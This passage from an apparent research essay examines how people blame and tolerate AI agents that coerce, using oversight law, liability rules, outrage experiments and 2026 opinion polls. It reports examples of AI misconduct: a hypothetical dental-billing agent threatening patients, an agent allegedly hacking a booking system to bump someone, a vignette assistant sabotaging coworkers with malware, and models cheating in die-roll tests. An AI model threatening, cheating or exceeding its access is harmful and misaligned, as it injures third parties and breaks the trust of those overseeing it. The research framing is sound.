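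Naming an operator means blame has consequences for someone who could otherwise stay anonymous. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. But a company could name someone who can't really control the agent, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight". The paper recommends testing whether reviewers have enough time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection from their employer. The dental practice could put a fake threat in the drafts to see whether the manager notices it and can stop it.

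Strict liability most directly weakens the claim that blaming the AI costs a company little, because the company pays regardless of what observers think of the agent. If the dental practice owes $100,000 for any threat, reading the letters is again worth $6,000 a year, and blaming someone else doesn't reduce the bill. But this works only for harms that the law covers. The manager could also lose her job for missing a threat, so the practice would still have to treat her fairly if it wanted a competent person to check the letters.

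All of these measures rely on people's wish to avoid blame or cost. Köbis and colleagues suggest making it harder for people to claim ignorance when they give an agent its instructions. The bill-collection service could ask the manager what the agent may say to patients who refuse to pay, so that she would have to either allow or forbid threats. Forbidding them might also restrain the agent. In the die-roll experiments, an explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions did more to stop the language models from cheating than a general reminder about honesty.

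## Whether weaker blame means greater public tolerance

Tolerance and low blame are different attitudes, though observers who blame an AI agent less than a human for the same threat might also be more willing to put up with such threats. A person tolerates coercion by AI agents if she thinks it is wrong but is still willing to let agents capable of it stay in use without new limits. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a threat isn't tolerating it in this sense.

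People can assign little blame to something and still refuse to tolerate it. They don't blame an elevator for dropping two floors, but they want it taken out of service. Conversely, passengers may blame an airline for losing their bags and still fly with it a month later.

People also seem willing to switch off an AI that has done nothing wrong. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans how acceptable they found items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Participants found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable, but they also accepted terminating an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to keep existing. They presumably would not need to blame an AI for a threat before agreeing to shut it down.

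Researchers have no single measure of tolerance. Some ask about moral outrage, meaning anger at a wrong, but a calm person can still want strict limits. Others look at whether people keep using AI, which can mislead because an agent's user and its victim are often different people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user might happily keep such an agent, but the person who lost the place never chose to deal with it. Support for restriction is closest to the definition of tolerance, though survey respondents can back a restriction without giving anything up.

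### Less outrage at algorithms

The best evidence on outrage comes from Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about AeonTech, a fictional company that hired almost none of the many women who applied for engineering jobs. Either a self-learning algorithm or a human HR specialist had screened the applications and consistently rated women lower.

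In the main test of outrage, 770 participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust at these actions. Ratings averaged 61.1 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the human (d = 0.42). The first 240 participants had not shown a reliable difference (p = .098), so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more, and the result held after they corrected for testing twice. A further study of 1,503 people in Britain, chosen to resemble the population, found a smaller difference (d = 0.26).

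Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged at the algorithm because they doubt that a machine can be prejudiced. Participants did see less prejudice in the algorithm (59.4) than in the specialist (74.7), and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. That doesn't prove that perceived prejudice caused the outrage, because people who were already angry at the specialist may have been quicker to see sexism, which would fit Alicke's idea of blame validation.

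Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite perception in a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The short abstract does not explain why these results differ, but they suggest that people don't always see machines as free of prejudice.

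People were also less likely to hold the company responsible, or to find it legally liable, when an algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had. In the taxi study, by contrast, people blamed a company much more for a self-driving car's crash than for a human driver's. Perhaps a sexist employee makes people suspect that the whole company is sexist, while a biased algorithm looks like a technical fault. A human driver's crash gives people no such reason to suspect the employer. People were more outraged at a biased algorithm when its creators were male programmers at a company known for sexist practices, which fits this explanation.

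The difference in outrage at humans and algorithms may be smaller for threats than for discrimination. An algorithm that gives women low ratings could be copying a pattern in old data, whereas the dental agent's letter openly states a demand and a penalty. Human blackmailers don't need to hate their victims, since most only want something from them, and people may find it easier to believe that a machine is pursuing a goal than that it dislikes women. Even if the difference were just as large, an average of 61 out of 100 for the algorithm still shows considerable outrage.

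### One agent's act and the reputation of the rest

In *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis used two preregistered experiments to test whether one AI's bad behavior changes what people think of other AIs. In the first, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant at a company with an urgent deadline. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted coworkers' work, and many employees got into trouble. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

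Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. The harmful act raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ reliably, so people generalized from one human assistant to others about as much as from one chatbot to others.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants.

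| Who participants rated | After the neutral act | After the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Participants expected slightly less immorality from the AI Ezal than from the human Ezal. But the AI's act worsened their view of AIs in general by more than a point, while the human's act barely changed their view of humanity. Participants also became less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern (from 4.28 to 3.65), but there was no reliable change in how much moral concern they thought humans deserve.

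The double standard is that the harmful act changed participants' ratings of AIs in general more than their ratings of humans. Even after the act, participants expected less immorality from AIs than from humans. The ratings of AIs may have changed more partly because people already know a great deal about humans. Suppose an observer has dealt with 100 people, 30 of whom treated her badly. One more bad experience raises the share from 30% to about 31%. If she has used only four AI systems, all well behaved, a fifth that threatens her raises the share from zero to 20%. Her opinion of AIs falls much further, although she still thinks better of them than of people.

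Manoli and colleagues suggest that people also see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. This could explain how an agent can receive less blame than a human while AIs as a group lose more standing. Blame depends on whether this agent was at fault, but the group's standing depends on how people expect other agents to behave. If an observer excuses the dental agent because its training made it threaten people, she has a reason to distrust every agent with the same training, whereas excusing a human clerk because he was having a bad day gives her no reason to distrust other clerks.

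Such distrust is reasonable for copies of one model, because they share their training. It makes less sense for AI in general, because models can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and newer Anthropic models did in AISI's simulated test.

The experiments measured expected behavior, not blame, so they support this explanation only indirectly. The paper reports that participants in the first experiment judged the chatbot itself more harshly than the human assistant, but its printed averages show the opposite (4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human). "Humans in general" is also an unusually broad group, and people might well generalize from one dishonest banker to other bankers, as they did from one human assistant to other human assistants.

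### What the 2026 surveys found

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after a summer of news about agents attacking real systems. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten American adults surveyed would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. The online survey ran from July 5 to August 1 and had 5,154 respondents. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

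Censuswide surveyed 2,000 British adults about AI agents specifically. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), 34% would give an agent no control over their lives, and another 27% preferred an agent that prepares actions and waits for approval. The headline says 84% are not ready to give agents significant control, but this is less striking than it sounds because it includes people who would give an agent moderate access.

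No major poll appears to have asked who should answer for an agent that threatens someone. The closest question is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), where 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The question was about concern rather than blame, but the answers suggest that most people still think about the humans behind AI. Some users also worry about their own liability. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that one in seven people in the Censuswide survey feared that agents could get them into legal trouble.

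Most Americans wanted more limits on AI both before and after the summer:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.
- In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.
- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers 2,140 adults interviewed between September 24 and 28. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly.
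- In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

The Quinnipiac question about standards is the most informative because it mentions a downside. But none of these questions was about coercion, and people had other reasons to want limits, such as fear for their jobs. The figures also can't show whether support rose over the year, because the questions were worded differently.

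Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share of Americans who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults. In September 2026 it was 53%. Opinion had therefore worsened before the summer's incidents, which seem to have made little difference to this answer. But the question was about daily life, and people can become more afraid of rogue agents without expecting one to disrupt their own lives.

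### Growing used to it, or turning against it

Some of this evidence suggests that the public will get used to coercive agents. Outrage leads people to punish wrongdoers and organize against them, and Bigman and colleagues warn that weaker outrage at algorithms could weaken collective action against discrimination. They also point out that people usually judge common acts less harshly than rare ones. Tax evasion, for example, seems less wrong if everyone does it. Similarly, the tenth news story about an agent's threat may bother readers less than the first.

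The weak point in this prediction is its assumption that nobody seems to be at fault. In the bank story, participants blamed a negligent developer heavily even when the AI had chosen the crime by itself. When there is nobody to blame, people may like the technology less for that reason. Eriksson and colleagues found that five qualities predicted how acceptable a use of AI seemed, and one was whether people thought it reduced accountability. People can also support limits on AI out of fear, without being angry at anyone.

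The opposite prediction is that one vivid case will turn the public against all AI agents. The results for Ezal support this prediction. *The AI Double Standard* also describes supporting evidence from earlier work by Longoni and colleagues. In their 13 experiments on government welfare programs, with more than 3,000 participants, people generalized from an AI's failure to other AIs more than from a human's failure to other humans.

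But participants in the Ezal experiments gave their ratings right after reading the story, and their opinions may have recovered within days. Outside the laboratory, the 2026 incidents did not visibly change the Quinnipiac figure, perhaps because many of the targets were companies and websites, which made the incidents less vivid. A story about a hospital clerk who lost her job after an agent blackmailed her could have a much greater effect, because she would be easier to sympathize with.

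There is little direct evidence on repetition. Eriksson and colleagues found, as they expected, that people with more experience of AI consider its uses more acceptable, but people who already approve of AI are also more likely to use it. Trends over time don't suggest that familiarity simply makes people more relaxed. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

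Continued use is weak evidence of tolerance, because 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. Others cut back without giving it up. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, July 2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit their AI use, largely over privacy and security concerns.

Researchers could test the two predictions by following the same people for several months and randomly assigning them to read one, three or six reports of agents making threats. After each report, participants would say how angry they were, whether they would keep using an agent, and what limits they wanted. The reports should also vary in whether a company was penalized for the threats. If people get used to threats because nobody seems to be at fault, their anger should fade faster when no company is penalized.

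Both predictions could be partly right. People may become less shocked by each new threat and keep using AI at work, but also grow more determined that the government should restrict it. The current surveys fit that outcome better than general acceptance or general rejection, although none of them measured reactions to a threat.

Much may also depend on whether people learn to tell AI systems apart. If they do, a company whose agent blackmails someone will lose customers. If they don't, careful companies' reputations will suffer too. Those companies would then gain less from making their own agents safe, but would have more reason to support rules that bind their competitors.
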